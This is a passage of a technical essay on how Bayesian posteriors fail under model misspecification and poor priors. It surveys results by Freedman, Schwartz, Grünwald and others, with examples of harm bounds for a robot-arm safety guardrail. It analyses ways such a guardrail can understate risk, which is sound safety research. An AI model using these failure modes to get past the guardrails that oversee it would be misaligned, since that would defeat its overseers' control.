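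The harm bound changes with the posterior. When tails lead by seven, the odds against 0.75 are $3^7$, or 2,187 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.001$, that hypothesis is then outside the plausible set, and the bound is 25 percent, half the true risk. The chance that the bound is this low is 24 percent at toss 100, 41 percent at toss 1,000 and 47 percent at toss 10,000. More data makes this error more likely, with its probability approaching one half.

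A reversal would reveal the mistake. If tails lead by seven, a learner who believes one of the two hypotheses is true must put the chance that the 0.75 hypothesis ever draws level again below one in a thousand. With a fair coin, that hypothesis is certain to draw level eventually, but the average wait is infinite, and the bound stays at 25 percent for much of it.

The 2014 paper on linear models has a similar example, in which the two hypotheses are that the coin's bias is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. If the coin is fair, at any sample size $n$ there is at least a 32 percent chance that one of the two has a posterior weight of only about $2^{-\sqrt{n}/2}$. At 400 tosses that weight is about one in a thousand, although neither hypothesis is better than the other.

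Data can also fail to favour the better hypothesis when two hypotheses are nearly equally good. If the hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8 and the true chance of heads is 0.6, then 0.8 is the better one, but there is about a 10 percent chance that 50 tosses will fail to favour it. If the true chance were 0.8, that probability would be well under one in ten thousand. Allowing every value between 0.2 and 0.8 solves the problem for this coin, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports that including such intermediate values is not enough in high-dimensional regression.

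Exact ties may be rare in practice. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, fit normal distributions with a mean of at most −1 or at least 1 to data whose true mean is 0, so −1 and 1 fit equally well. They call this example "somewhat artificial" and know of no more interesting one in the large models they study. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even though the model is wrong. The 0.4 coin is the more worrying example because it doesn't require an exact tie.

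### The right centre with the wrong spread

Few realistic models have only two hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 theorem covers classes too rich for any finite list of parameters, such as all smooth curves. It requires the prior to put enough weight near the best approximation $P^*$, and it limits the complexity of the class. Then, for a sequence of distances $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks to zero and a large enough constant $M$,

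$$P\big(d(P, P^*) \ge M\varepsilon_n \mid Z_{1:n}\big) \to 0,$$

where $d$ is a suitable measure of distance between distributions. The posterior thus closes in on the best approximation, and the theorem gives a rate at which it does so.

A misspecified model can still be right about the part that the user cares about. In regression, the aim is to learn how an outcome depends on other measurements. A learner who wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed can still recover the right curve.

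The learner's uncertainty about that part may still be wrong. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows this for smooth models with finitely many parameters. The classical Bernstein-von Mises theorem covers correctly specified models. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable, and the posterior's spread matches the sampling error of that estimate. A 95 percent credible interval, which contains 95 percent of the posterior weight, therefore contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments.

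Under misspecification, the posterior is still approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_n$, and the estimate approaches the best approximation $\theta^*$. But the posterior covariance and the sampling covariance of the estimate are now two different matrices:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}}_{\text{posterior}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

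Here $V$ is the curvature of the divergence at $\theta^*$, and $\Lambda$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ varies from one observation to the next. In a correctly specified model $\Lambda = V$, and the two expressions agree. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a normal model that has an unknown mean and a variance the user has fixed at 1. If the true variance is 4, then $V = 1$ and $\Lambda = 4$. The 95 percent credible interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ to either side of the estimate, but the estimate has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The interval therefore contains the true mean only when the estimate is within 0.98 standard errors of it, which happens about 67 percent of the time. More data do not help, because the interval and the standard error shrink at the same rate.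 Coverage is about 16 percent if the true variance is 100 and above 99.9 percent if it is one quarter. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds both overconfidence and excessive caution in models with several layers of parameters.

A posterior that is too narrow drops hypotheses from the plausible set too soon, and the resulting harm can be worse than a coverage of 67 percent suggests. Suppose the observations are sideways swings of the robot arm, and a swing of more than 3 units to the right injures someone. If the true mean is 0 and the true variance is 4, the chance of injury is 6.7 percent per swing. The best approximation has the right mean but a variance of 1, which gives a chance of 0.13 percent, about a fiftieth of the true figure. The class also contains a hypothesis that gives the correct 6.7 percent, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance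 of 1. But because its mean is wrong, its odds relative to the best approximation fall to one in a thousand after about six observations on average.

### Why a small divergence does not mean a similar risk

Minimizing divergence penalizes errors in both directions, but a safety bound fails only if the estimate is too low. For the fair coin, 0.4 has the smaller divergence, but 0.7 would have been safe.

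A small divergence limits the size of the error. According to Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, two distributions with divergence $D$ cannot differ by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability of any event. For the 0.4 hypothesis this gives 10.1 percentage points, and the actual gap is 10. An operator who knew $D$ could make the bound safe by adding this margin. But calculating $D$ requires knowing the true distribution, and Berk's theorem guarantees only that the best approximation has the smallest divergence in the class, which may still be large.

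The margin is also too coarse for rare harms. In the earlier robot arm example, one hypothesis understates by a factor of 100 how often the arm swings out of its cage. Its divergence of 0.0036 gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points, about 42 times the true risk of one in a thousand. A guardrail that added this margin to every estimate could not distinguish a dangerous lift from a safe one.

For a single coin, a finer list of hypotheses is an easy remedy. With one hypothesis at every whole percentage, the best approximation is never much more than half a percentage point from the true bias. The remedy is harder to use in larger problems because the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities. Ten unknown probabilities on the same grid produce about $10^{20}$ combinations, and an even prior gives each a weight of about $10^{-20}$.

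Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the best approximation generally has no real-life interpretation, although it sometimes gets particular features right. In an exponential family, a group of standard models that includes the coin with every bias allowed, the best approximation matches the true mean. This makes the average rate of harm correct, but a guardrail has to judge individual actions. Suppose the robot arm drops 5 percent of crates when its motor is cold and 35 percent when it is warm, and spends half its time in each state. The best fixed rate is then 20 percent, which is 15 points too low for every lift with a warm motor.

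A hypothesis's divergence from the observed data does not limit its error about actions that nobody has tried. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) note that several hypotheses can share the minimum divergence because they differ only on outcomes that the true process never produces. Likewise, two hypotheses can both have zero divergence while one gives an untried action a 1 percent probability of harm and the other gives it 90 percent.

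## Priors that miss a truth lying inside the class

When an observation can take infinitely many values, enlarging the class until it contains the truth may not be enough. A prior can put positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead the learner to a wrong answer, however much data arrives. With a coin, by contrast, the posterior finds the true bias whenever the prior puts positive weight on every open interval around it, as Diaconis and Freedman (1986) note in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*.

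### Doob's theorem and its exceptional set

The proof that Bengio and colleagues give for independent data rests on Doob's theorem, which covers far more than countable classes. Let $\Pi$ be the prior, and suppose that different parameter values give different distributions of the data. Under mild technical conditions, there is a set of parameter values with prior probability one such that, for every true value $\theta_0$ in the set and every neighbourhood $U$ of $\theta_0$,

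$$\Pi(U \mid Z_{1:n}) \to 1$$

with probability one.

*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gives a short proof. It treats the parameter as a random draw from the prior, which then generates the data. An infinite run of data would reveal the parameter, because long-run frequencies determine the distribution. The learner's successive estimates form a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. With probability one over the joint draw of parameter and data, they converge to the estimate based on the infinite run, which is the true value. The parameter values at which learning fails must therefore have a total prior probability of zero.

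This guarantee is limited because the size of the exceptional set depends on the prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the simplest case, a prior with all its weight on the value zero. The learner never learns any other value, but the theorem still holds because all the other values together have prior probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) argues that this kind of criticism is misplaced, since a well-chosen prior guarantees convergence on a very large set. With a uniform prior on the robot arm's drop rate, for instance, the exceptional set has zero length. The same paper concedes that with infinitely many parameters the exceptional set can be very large even for a prior that seems well chosen. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out that nobody can use the theorem to check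 a particular value, because it doesn't identify which values are in the exceptional set.

### Freedman's counterexample

Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature picks the parameter by a random mechanism that the statistician knows. A statistician who chose the prior for convenience needs to know where the method fails. Freedman showed that with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior weight. With countably infinitely many outcomes, this condition is not enough. For any truth that gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, and any wrong distribution, some prior puts positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth, yet its posterior converges to the wrong distribution for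 almost every sequence of data.

Diaconis and Freedman recount an example in which the true distribution and the wrong one that the posterior converges to are both geometric. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator presses the robot arm's stop button and counts the seconds until the arm halts. Harm occurs if the arm is still moving after five seconds. In truth, the arm halts with probability 1/4 in each second, so the risk of harm is 24 percent. The prior puts half its weight on a wrong hypothesis, under which the arm halts with probability 3/4 in each second and the risk is only 0.1 percent. The other half is spread over hypotheses $h_1, h_2, \dots$, where $h_k$ matches the truth except that it rules out halting times above $k$ seconds and rescales the remaining probabilities. As $k$ grows, $h_k$ gets arbitrarily close to the truth.

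But eventually the arm takes more than $k$ seconds to halt, and the weight of $h_k$ drops to zero. After 100 stops the longest time is typically about 18 seconds, so only hypotheses with $k$ of about 18 or more survive. If the prior weight of $h_k$ is proportional to $e^{-2^k}$, the survivors started with a weight of around $e^{-262{,}000}$. The wrong hypothesis has lost a factor of only about $e^{220}$ relative to the truth, so it takes nearly all the posterior weight, and the guardrail reports a risk of 0.1 percent.

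A basic check would expose this mistake, because the recorded times average four seconds and the surviving hypothesis predicts an average of 1.3. Giving the exact truth a prior weight of one in a billion would also fix it, since the truth's posterior weight would match the wrong hypothesis's after about nine stops on average. Even a tiny prior weight on the truth is a much stronger condition than having hypotheses arbitrarily close to it.

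Freedman traces the failure to the tails. A finite dataset covers only finitely many of the possible outcomes, but the learner has to draw conclusions about all of them, so a prior with a strong prejudice about the unseen ones can keep the posterior from converging to the truth. This is a concern for safety bounds because rare accidents are in the tails. Freedman also proposed priors that avoid the problem. In one of them, the probability of the first outcome is a random piece broken off a stick of length one, the probability of the second is a random piece of the remainder, and so on. Under mild conditions, the posterior from such a "tail-free" prior converges to the truth, whichever distribution that is. However, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that adding extra weight on a single distribution can destroy this property. A designer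 could therefore break a sound prior by adding weight to a favourite hypothesis.

### The location problem

Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example uses a prior that a practising statistician had recommended, whereas many Bayesians had replied to Freedman's earlier example that nobody would ever use a prior like his. The task is to estimate an unknown position $\theta$ from measurements $X_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ have an unknown distribution symmetric around zero. The prior on $\theta$ is standard normal. The prior on the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet prior (a common choice for unknown distributions), centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

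If the true position is 0, then for some smooth error distributions the estimate ends up near a wrong value $\gamma$ about half the time and near $-\gamma$ the other half. A Dirichlet prior generates only discrete distributions, which produce repeated values, whereas real measurements from a smooth distribution are all different. In these cases the calculation behaves almost as if the errors were known to be Cauchy, and the posterior favours the $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $\log(1+(X-\theta)^2)$. Suppose nearly all errors are close to $a$ or $-a$, with $a > 1$. The average is then about

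$$H(\theta) = \tfrac12 \log\big[(1+(a-\theta)^2)(1+(a+\theta)^2)\big],$$

which has a local maximum at the true position and its minimum at $\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$. With $a = 2$, the wrong values are about 1.73 and −1.73. Each measurement favours them over the truth by 0.22 on the log scale, which makes a factor of about five billion after 100 measurements. The posterior swings between the two, much as it did for the coin with tied hypotheses. The plain average of the measurements would have converged to the truth.

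Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate converges if the error density rises to a single peak and then falls, so the failure requires errors with several peaks. In a reply printed with the paper, Barron (1986) blames the choice of prior, because the Dirichlet mixture gives the data an exponentially lower probability than any model of independent draws from a fixed density. Others object that the troublesome error distribution is smooth and therefore outside the prior's support. Diaconis and Freedman answer that the prior puts positive weight on every open set around it. They add that the prior gives zero weight to every particular distribution, so one could make the same excuse afterwards for any truth that caused trouble. They advise simulating data from various truths before using a prior, and revising the prior if the posterior goes wrong, but this works only if someone thinks to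 simulate the truth that causes the problem.

### Schwartz's condition

Schwartz had already given a condition that rules out both failures. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior must put positive weight on the hypotheses within Kullback-Leibler divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth $p_0$:

$$\Pi\big(\{\theta : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) < \varepsilon\}\big) > 0.$$

There must also be a statistical test that separates the truth from all the hypotheses outside a neighbourhood $U$, with error rates that shrink to zero uniformly over those hypotheses. The posterior weight outside $U$ then tends to zero with probability one. The proof uses the test to show that the average likelihood outside $U$, relative to the truth, shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ for some $r > 0$. The relative likelihood of hypotheses within divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth shrinks no faster than about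 $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which is slower if we choose $\varepsilon$ smaller than $r$.

In the stop-button example, every $h_k$ gives zero probability to outcomes that do occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. The same is true of the discrete distributions in the location problem. Schwartz's theorem replaces Doob's unidentified exceptional set with a condition a statistician can check for each possible truth. If $U$ contains the hypotheses nearly right about the frequency of one observable event, the test only has to compare that frequency with the data, so the condition on the prior is sufficient by itself. A learner whose prior meets this condition will eventually get the overall rate of recorded accidents right.

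Closeness in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, would not be enough. In one of Schwartz's examples, the truth is uniform between 0 and 1, and each rival has a density of only about $e^{-1/\theta}$ on an interval of width $\theta$ at the left end. As $\theta$ shrinks, the total variation distance goes to zero, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence goes to one because the interval's width times the log density ratio there stays near one. A prior that thins out exponentially fast near $\theta = 0$ then leads the posterior away from the truth. With a uniform prior, the posterior converges to the truth even though Schwartz's condition still fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) describes a model in which no prior satisfies the condition and the posterior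 still converges.

### A harm bound for a continuum of hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues' proof for independent data needs a countable class because, under a smooth prior on a continuum, the true hypothesis has zero weight and may be in Doob's exceptional set. Their proof for dependent data also fails under such a prior, because it starts from the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior weight, which would be infinite.

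A version of the bound for neighbourhoods would have to divide the hypotheses into cells, keep every cell with enough posterior weight, and use the highest harm estimate in those cells. For independent data, Schwartz's two conditions would ensure that the cell containing the truth is kept after enough observations. The bound would be useful only if hypotheses that predict similar data also predict similar harm. In another of Schwartz's examples, the data are uniform between 0 and 1 if $\theta = 1$, and uniform between 0 and $2/\theta$ if $\theta$ is between 1 and 2. If the truth is $\theta = 1$ and the prior is uniform, the posterior concentrates near 2, where the predicted data are almost identical to those for $\theta = 1$.

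Suppose an untried action has a 90 percent risk if $\theta = 1$ and a 1 percent risk if $\theta$ is near 2. If the cells are intervals of $\theta$, the cell around 1 loses its weight and the bound falls to 1 percent. If the cells instead group hypotheses by their predicted data, 1 and the values near 2 share a cell, and the bound stays at 90 percent even when the real risk is 1 percent. Schwartz points out that giving $\theta = 1$ some weight of its own restores convergence.

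Dependent data need a different argument, since Doob's theorem can fail even for independent observations that do not share one distribution, as *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) shows. One option is a countable grid containing a stand-in $h$ for the truth. Suppose that $h$ has positive prior weight and that its prediction for each next observation is always within total variation distance $\rho$ of the true one. Over $n$ observations, the probabilities of any event under the two processes differ by at most $n\rho$. Applying Proposition 4.2 to $h$ then gives

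$$\Pr\big(\text{for some } t \le n,\; P(h \mid Z_{1:t}) < \delta P(h)\big) \le \delta + n\rho.$$

If $h$ never understates harm by more than a known margin, adding that margin to $h$ gives a harm bound, but the guarantee weakens as observations accumulate. When $\rho$ is one in a million, the permitted failure probability rises by one percentage point every 10,000 observations. When a drop rate is modeled on a grid of whole percentages, $\rho$ can be 0.005, and the permitted failure probability then reaches 1 after 200 observations, which leaves the guarantee empty.

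### Brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) ask how much a slight change to the model can alter a conclusion. They report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. But for continuous quantities measured finely enough, an arbitrarily small change to the model can produce almost any conclusion the original class allowed.

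Their example is estimating the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation at 0.5. In the original model, a parameter $\theta$ with a uniform prior shifts the distribution from one end of the interval to the other, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The altered model differs only in a narrow gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower for every $\theta$ below 0.999. Narrowing the gap makes the total variation distance between the models arbitrarily small. But the observation lies in the gap, so it gives those values of $\theta$ a billion times less weight than in the original model. The values above 0.999, which had a thousandth of the prior weight, now have most of the posterior weight, and the estimate moves close to 1. A similar alteration moves it close to 0.

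The general theorem allows any alteration that moves each hypothesis by less than a chosen distance. The distance can be total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also treats distributions as close when they differ by small shifts in the outcomes. Let $\Phi$ be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of harm, and let $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ be the lowest and highest posterior estimates of it that the allowed alterations can produce. If the prior leaves out no part of the class, and small intervals have small probability under every hypothesis, then for fine enough measurements

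$$\mathcal{L} \le \inf_h \Phi(h) \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_h \Phi(h) \le \mathcal{U},$$

whatever the data and however many observations there are.

A related theorem fixes the prior distribution of the first $k$ moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) and leaves the rest of the prior free. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), by the same three researchers, shows that the estimated mean can then fall anywhere from 0 to 1, for any $k$, if the measurements are fine enough. For one observation measured to within $\delta$, the highest estimate is at least $1 - 4e(2k\delta/e)^{1/(2k+1)}$. With one moment fixed, a precision of one in a million puts this bound at 0.9. With ten moments fixed, guaranteeing the same 0.9 requires a precision of about $10^{-44}$, far beyond any instrument, although brittleness may appear at coarser precision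 than the formula guarantees.

One objection is that the worst priors depend on the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that this is true of every Bayesian sensitivity analysis, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole method. Another objection is that these priors make the observed data extremely improbable. To test this, Owhadi and colleagues require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor $c$ of a reference value. In an example where the prior estimate of an event's probability is at most 50 percent, the highest posterior estimate is $1/(1+c^{-2})$, which is 80 percent for $c = 2$ and 99 percent for $c = 10$. Setting $c = 1$ keeps the estimate from moving, but only by preventing the learner from learning anything. If the factor applies to each of $n$ observations separately, $c^{-2}$ becomes $c^{-2n}$, and with $c = 1.1$ the highest posterior estimate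 reaches 99 percent after 25 observations.

The result also depends on what counts as a small change, as Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting a deep, narrow gap in a density barely changes it in total variation, but makes an observation inside the gap far less likely. A stricter measure could limit the ratio of the densities at every point. With a tolerance of 0.01 percent, the estimate in the same example would rise only from 50 to 50.5 percent after 100 observations. But no finite dataset can confirm that a model is this close to the truth everywhere. Switching to Kullback-Leibler divergence does not remove the problem either. Owhadi and colleagues cite a result that the posterior's local sensitivity becomes infinite as the data grow.

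They also accept that robustness can be measured in ways other than worst-case ranges, such as by how often two priors disagree on randomly drawn data. This measure suits a guardrail better, because its designer fixes the hypothesis class before the data arrive, and the data will usually fall outside a narrow gap. By the inequality for stand-ins, a distance of one in a million between the stand-in and the truth adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability over 1,000 observations. But the inequality assumes that the stand-in is this close to the truth in every situation the agent can bring about, including those where nobody has collected data.

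## A regression experiment in which the posterior drifts to bad models

The counterexamples of Freedman and Diaconis require a prior with almost no weight near the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the model is misspecified, the posterior can favor bad models even if the best hypothesis has ample prior weight. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen show this for linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Their hypothesis class contains the exact regression line, yet the posterior at first moves away from it as data arrive.

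### The data and the model

The learner predicts an outcome $Y$ from up to 50 measurements $X_1, \dots, X_{50}$. Every hypothesis in the class has the form

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j X_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The hypotheses differ in how many measurements they use ($p$, from 0 to 50), in their coefficients and in their noise variance $\sigma^2$. Within each hypothesis, the variance is the same for every value of the measurements.

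The data violate this last assumption. For each observation, Grünwald and van Ommen toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they draw the measurements from independent standard normal distributions and set $Y$ to $0.1(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4)$ plus normal noise with variance 1/20. If it lands heads, they set all the measurements and the outcome to exactly zero, as if half the entries in the robot arm's log came from times when the arm was switched off. These easy points look harmless because they lie exactly on the true regression line.

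The best approximation uses the first four measurements, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and zero. It gives the correct mean of $Y$ for every set of measurements and has the smallest expected squared error in the class. Its variance equals its actual average squared error. It is wrong only in assigning the same noise variance to every point.

The prior weight of the model with $p$ measurements is proportional to $1/[(p+2)(\ln(p+2))^2]$, so the model with four measurements gets about 2.8 percent of the weight and the one with all 50 gets about 0.07 percent. Within each model, the coefficients have normal priors centred on zero, and the variance has a standard inverse-gamma prior. Replacing the prior on $p$ with a uniform one made no visible difference.

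### Three times the risk

Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. Up to about 100 observations, the squared-error risk of the posterior's predictions was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior favoured models with far more than four measurements, and it was overconfident, predicting a smaller squared error than the actual one. After about 100 observations, it slowly recovered. With 100 candidate measurements instead of 50, a similar recovery took many more observations.

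In a control experiment, every point had noise with variance 1/40, so the model was correct. Ordinary Bayes then did very well, and raising the number of candidates from 50 to 100 made little difference. The large models therefore cause problems only when the noise assumption is wrong.

The failure also occurred when Grünwald and van Ommen used only the 50-measurement model, and it persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points were scattered slightly around zero. Cross-validation also had severe problems with these data, as did AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing the size of a model. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study.

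The experiment does not prove inconsistency in the strict sense, because with finitely many candidate measurements the posterior eventually recovers. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from the slower recovery with 100 candidates that with infinitely many it would never recover. In the 2017 journal version, they add that their model violates one of the weakest conditions known to guarantee consistency under misspecification. The violation only suggests inconsistency, since a posterior can be consistent without meeting a sufficient condition.

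### Hypercompression

Bayes' rule scores each model by its log loss in predicting each observation from the earlier ones. Each prediction is an average over the model's hypotheses, weighted by the current posterior, and this average can score well even if every hypothesis in it is poor.

Suppose a coin is fair and the hypotheses for the chance of heads are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.9. The best single hypothesis is 0.35, with a divergence of 0.047 from the truth, compared with 0.511 for each of the other two. But an equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct. The mixture can predict better than any one hypothesis because the class is not convex and the mixture lies outside it.

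With three hypotheses this advantage is brief, because a single head changes the odds between the 0.9 and 0.1 hypotheses from even to 9 to 1. The advantage lasts only if, at each step, the class still has hypotheses that fit the past data about equally well but disagree about the next observation. This can remain true for a long time in a regression model with 50 free coefficients.

After $n$ observations, about $n/2$ of the points are noisy. While there are fewer noisy points than coefficients, many settings of the coefficients pass close to all of them, and these settings fit best with a very small noise variance. At an easy point, all the measurements are zero, so these hypotheses all predict an outcome near zero and score very well because their variance is small. At a new noisy point, each one gives a narrow prediction centered on a wrong value, but the centers differ, so the average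 of the predictions is a wide distribution. The average is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide at the noisy ones, like the real noise, and no single hypothesis in the class can have this shape.

Some illustrative numbers show how large the effect can be. Let every hypothesis in the mixture have a noise variance of 0.0025. At noisy points, let their predictions scatter with a variance of 0.1475 around an average whose squared error is 0.15, three times that of the best hypothesis. The expected log loss, compared with the best hypothesis, is then:

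| | Easy point | Noisy point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | −1.15 | +0.40 | −0.38 |
| Typical member of the mixture | −1.15 | +57.3 | +28.1 |

The mixture scores 0.38 better per observation than the best hypothesis, although its squared error is three times as large and its typical member scores 28 worse. Each new noisy point eliminates most of the current members, but the posterior moves to other coefficients that also fit the new point. This stops once the noisy points outnumber the coefficients. With 50 coefficients, that happens at around 100 observations, which would explain the timing of the recovery.

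Grünwald and van Ommen call the phenomenon hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. A Bayesian who trusts the model considers it nearly impossible. If the true hypothesis is a random draw from the prior, the chance that the posterior average's total log loss is lower than the true hypothesis's by $K$ or more, at a given sample size, is at most $e^{-K}$. In the run they plotted, the posterior average's lead over the best hypothesis exceeded 30 after about 90 observations. If the model were correct, the probability of such a lead would be below one in ten trillion.

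None of this breaks the guarantee on a Bayesian learner's total log loss. In this experiment the expected excess over the best hypothesis is at most about $3\ln n$ plus a constant, and $3\ln n$ is 13.8 at 100 observations. For a single hypothesis, the expected log loss is

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12 \ln(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so a hypothesis whose log loss is close to the minimum also has a squared error close to the minimum. The formula does not apply to mixtures, so the guarantee on log loss doesn't limit the squared error here. It limits the error in a harm estimate even less.

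### A countable class in which the posterior never recovers

For a related classification problem there is a proof. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a class in which the posterior stays on bad hypotheses however much data arrives. They published the result in 2004 and extended it in 2007. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that looks for the shortest encoding of the data.)

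Each example has a label, such as harmful or harmless, and the learner has an infinite list of classifiers that predict it. In one instance of the construction, the good classifier $c_0$ is wrong 20 percent of the time. The bad classifiers $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are all correct on easy examples, which make up 40 percent of the data, and guess independently at random on the rest, so each is wrong 30 percent of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner assumes that the best classifier has the same error rate $\theta$ on every example. The best approximation to the true distribution is then $c_0$ with $\theta = 0.2$.

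After $m$ examples, about $0.6m$ of them are hard. A given bad classifier has guessed them all correctly with probability $2^{-0.6m}$, so there is probably one with a perfect record among roughly the first $2^{0.6m}$. The prior weight of the $k$th classifier falls only about as fast as $1/k$, so this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about $2^{-0.6m}$. With $\theta$ close to zero, its likelihood is close to one. The likelihood of $c_0$, which has made about $0.2m$ mistakes, is at most about $2^{-H(0.2)m} = 2^{-0.72m}$, where

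$$H(\mu) = -\mu\log_2\mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu).$$

At 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier is ahead by a factor of roughly $2^{122}$, which outweighs the smaller terms left out of this calculation and any reasonable prior advantage of $c_0$. Its predictions are only guesses, so it soon makes mistakes on new examples, but by then another classifier further down the list has classified every example so far correctly.

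If $c_0$ has error rate $\mu$, the argument works when the bad classifiers' error rate is anywhere between $\mu$ and $H(\mu)/2$. The gap between the two error rates can reach 16 percentage points, when $c_0$ is wrong 20 percent of the time and the bad classifiers are wrong almost 36 percent of the time. A prior that falls faster, as $1/k^d$ with $d$ above one, narrows this range, but Grünwald and Langford can still produce the failure by making $\mu$ small enough.

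The prior weight of $c_0$ can be any number below one. *Safe learning* (Grünwald, 2010) describes the construction as a countable family containing a distribution that is within a small divergence of the truth and has a prior weight of, for example, one half. The posterior can drift away from the best approximation even when that approximation fits well and has a large prior weight.

### When the posterior finds the closest hypotheses

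Bengio and colleagues remark, without proof, that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when the truth is outside the class. Their remark concerns countable classes and independent observations.

The Grünwald-Langford construction shows that the remark does not hold for all countable classes. The class is uncountable if $\theta$ varies, but Grünwald and Langford note that a version of the proof works with $\theta$ fixed at one value. With $\theta = 0.1$, a lucky classifier gains $0.2\log_2 9$, or about 0.63 bits per example, over $c_0$, and its low prior weight offsets only 0.6 of that. The hypothesis based on $c_0$ is still the unique closest one, yet its posterior weight tends to zero.

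It is true for finite classes, provided the divergences are finite, because by the law of large numbers, enough data rules out finitely many rivals together. In an infinite class, there can always be some rival that has fit the data well so far by chance. In the version with $\theta = 0.1$, the log-likelihood ratio of a bad classifier to $c_0$ falls by an average of 0.22 per example, but the likelihood ratio for a single example averages about 1.9. The average odds therefore grow because of rare lucky streaks, even though the typical odds shrink toward zero.

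This suggests a condition under which the remark does hold for an infinite countable class. Suppose that a single hypothesis $h^*$ is closest to the real distribution $p_0$, with finite divergence and positive prior weight, and that for every other hypothesis $h$

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim p_0}\!\left[\frac{p_h(Z)}{p_{h^*}(Z)}\right] \le 1.$$

The combined odds of any group of rivals against $h^*$ then never rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the rivals after the first $k$ are unlikely ever to gain much weight if $k$ is large, and the first $k$ lose their weight by the law of large numbers. Proposition 4.2 also holds for $h^*$, so a small enough threshold $\alpha$ keeps $h^*$ in the plausible set with high probability.

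The condition means that no mixture of hypotheses in the class predicts better than $h^*$ in log loss, which rules out hypercompression. It holds automatically if $h^*$ is the truth or if the class is convex, because a better mixture would then be a member of the class. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7, the condition fails because the average ratio is 1.125, but the posterior still concentrates on 0.4 because the class is finite.

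Grünwald and Langford name two kinds of classes for which consistency under misspecification is known. The first is simple classes, such as smooth models with finitely many parameters, where Berk's theorem gives convergence to neighbourhoods of the closest hypotheses. The second is convex classes, which can be very large, under further technical conditions. Making a class convex for regression would mean allowing the noise to be any mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. In classification, the closest member of the enlarged class may make more mistakes than the best classifier in the original one.

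Because the remark fails for the Grünwald-Langford class, the argument for Proposition 3.3 doesn't guarantee an upper bound even on the harm that the closest hypothesis predicts. The maximum over the plausible set may still be high on a hard example if several lucky classifiers remain and disagree. But if $c_0$ alone predicts harm from some new action, the guardrail no longer uses that prediction once $c_0$ leaves the set.

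### Better noise models

One reply is that the statistician should use a better noise model. If the variance could differ between easy and noisy points, the regression class would contain the truth. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, ordinary Bayes did very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it on the noisy points alone. Grünwald and Langford make a similar concession about decision trees. Bayesians usually give each leaf its own noise rate, which lets the trees express every possible relation between inputs and labels but makes the class much larger.

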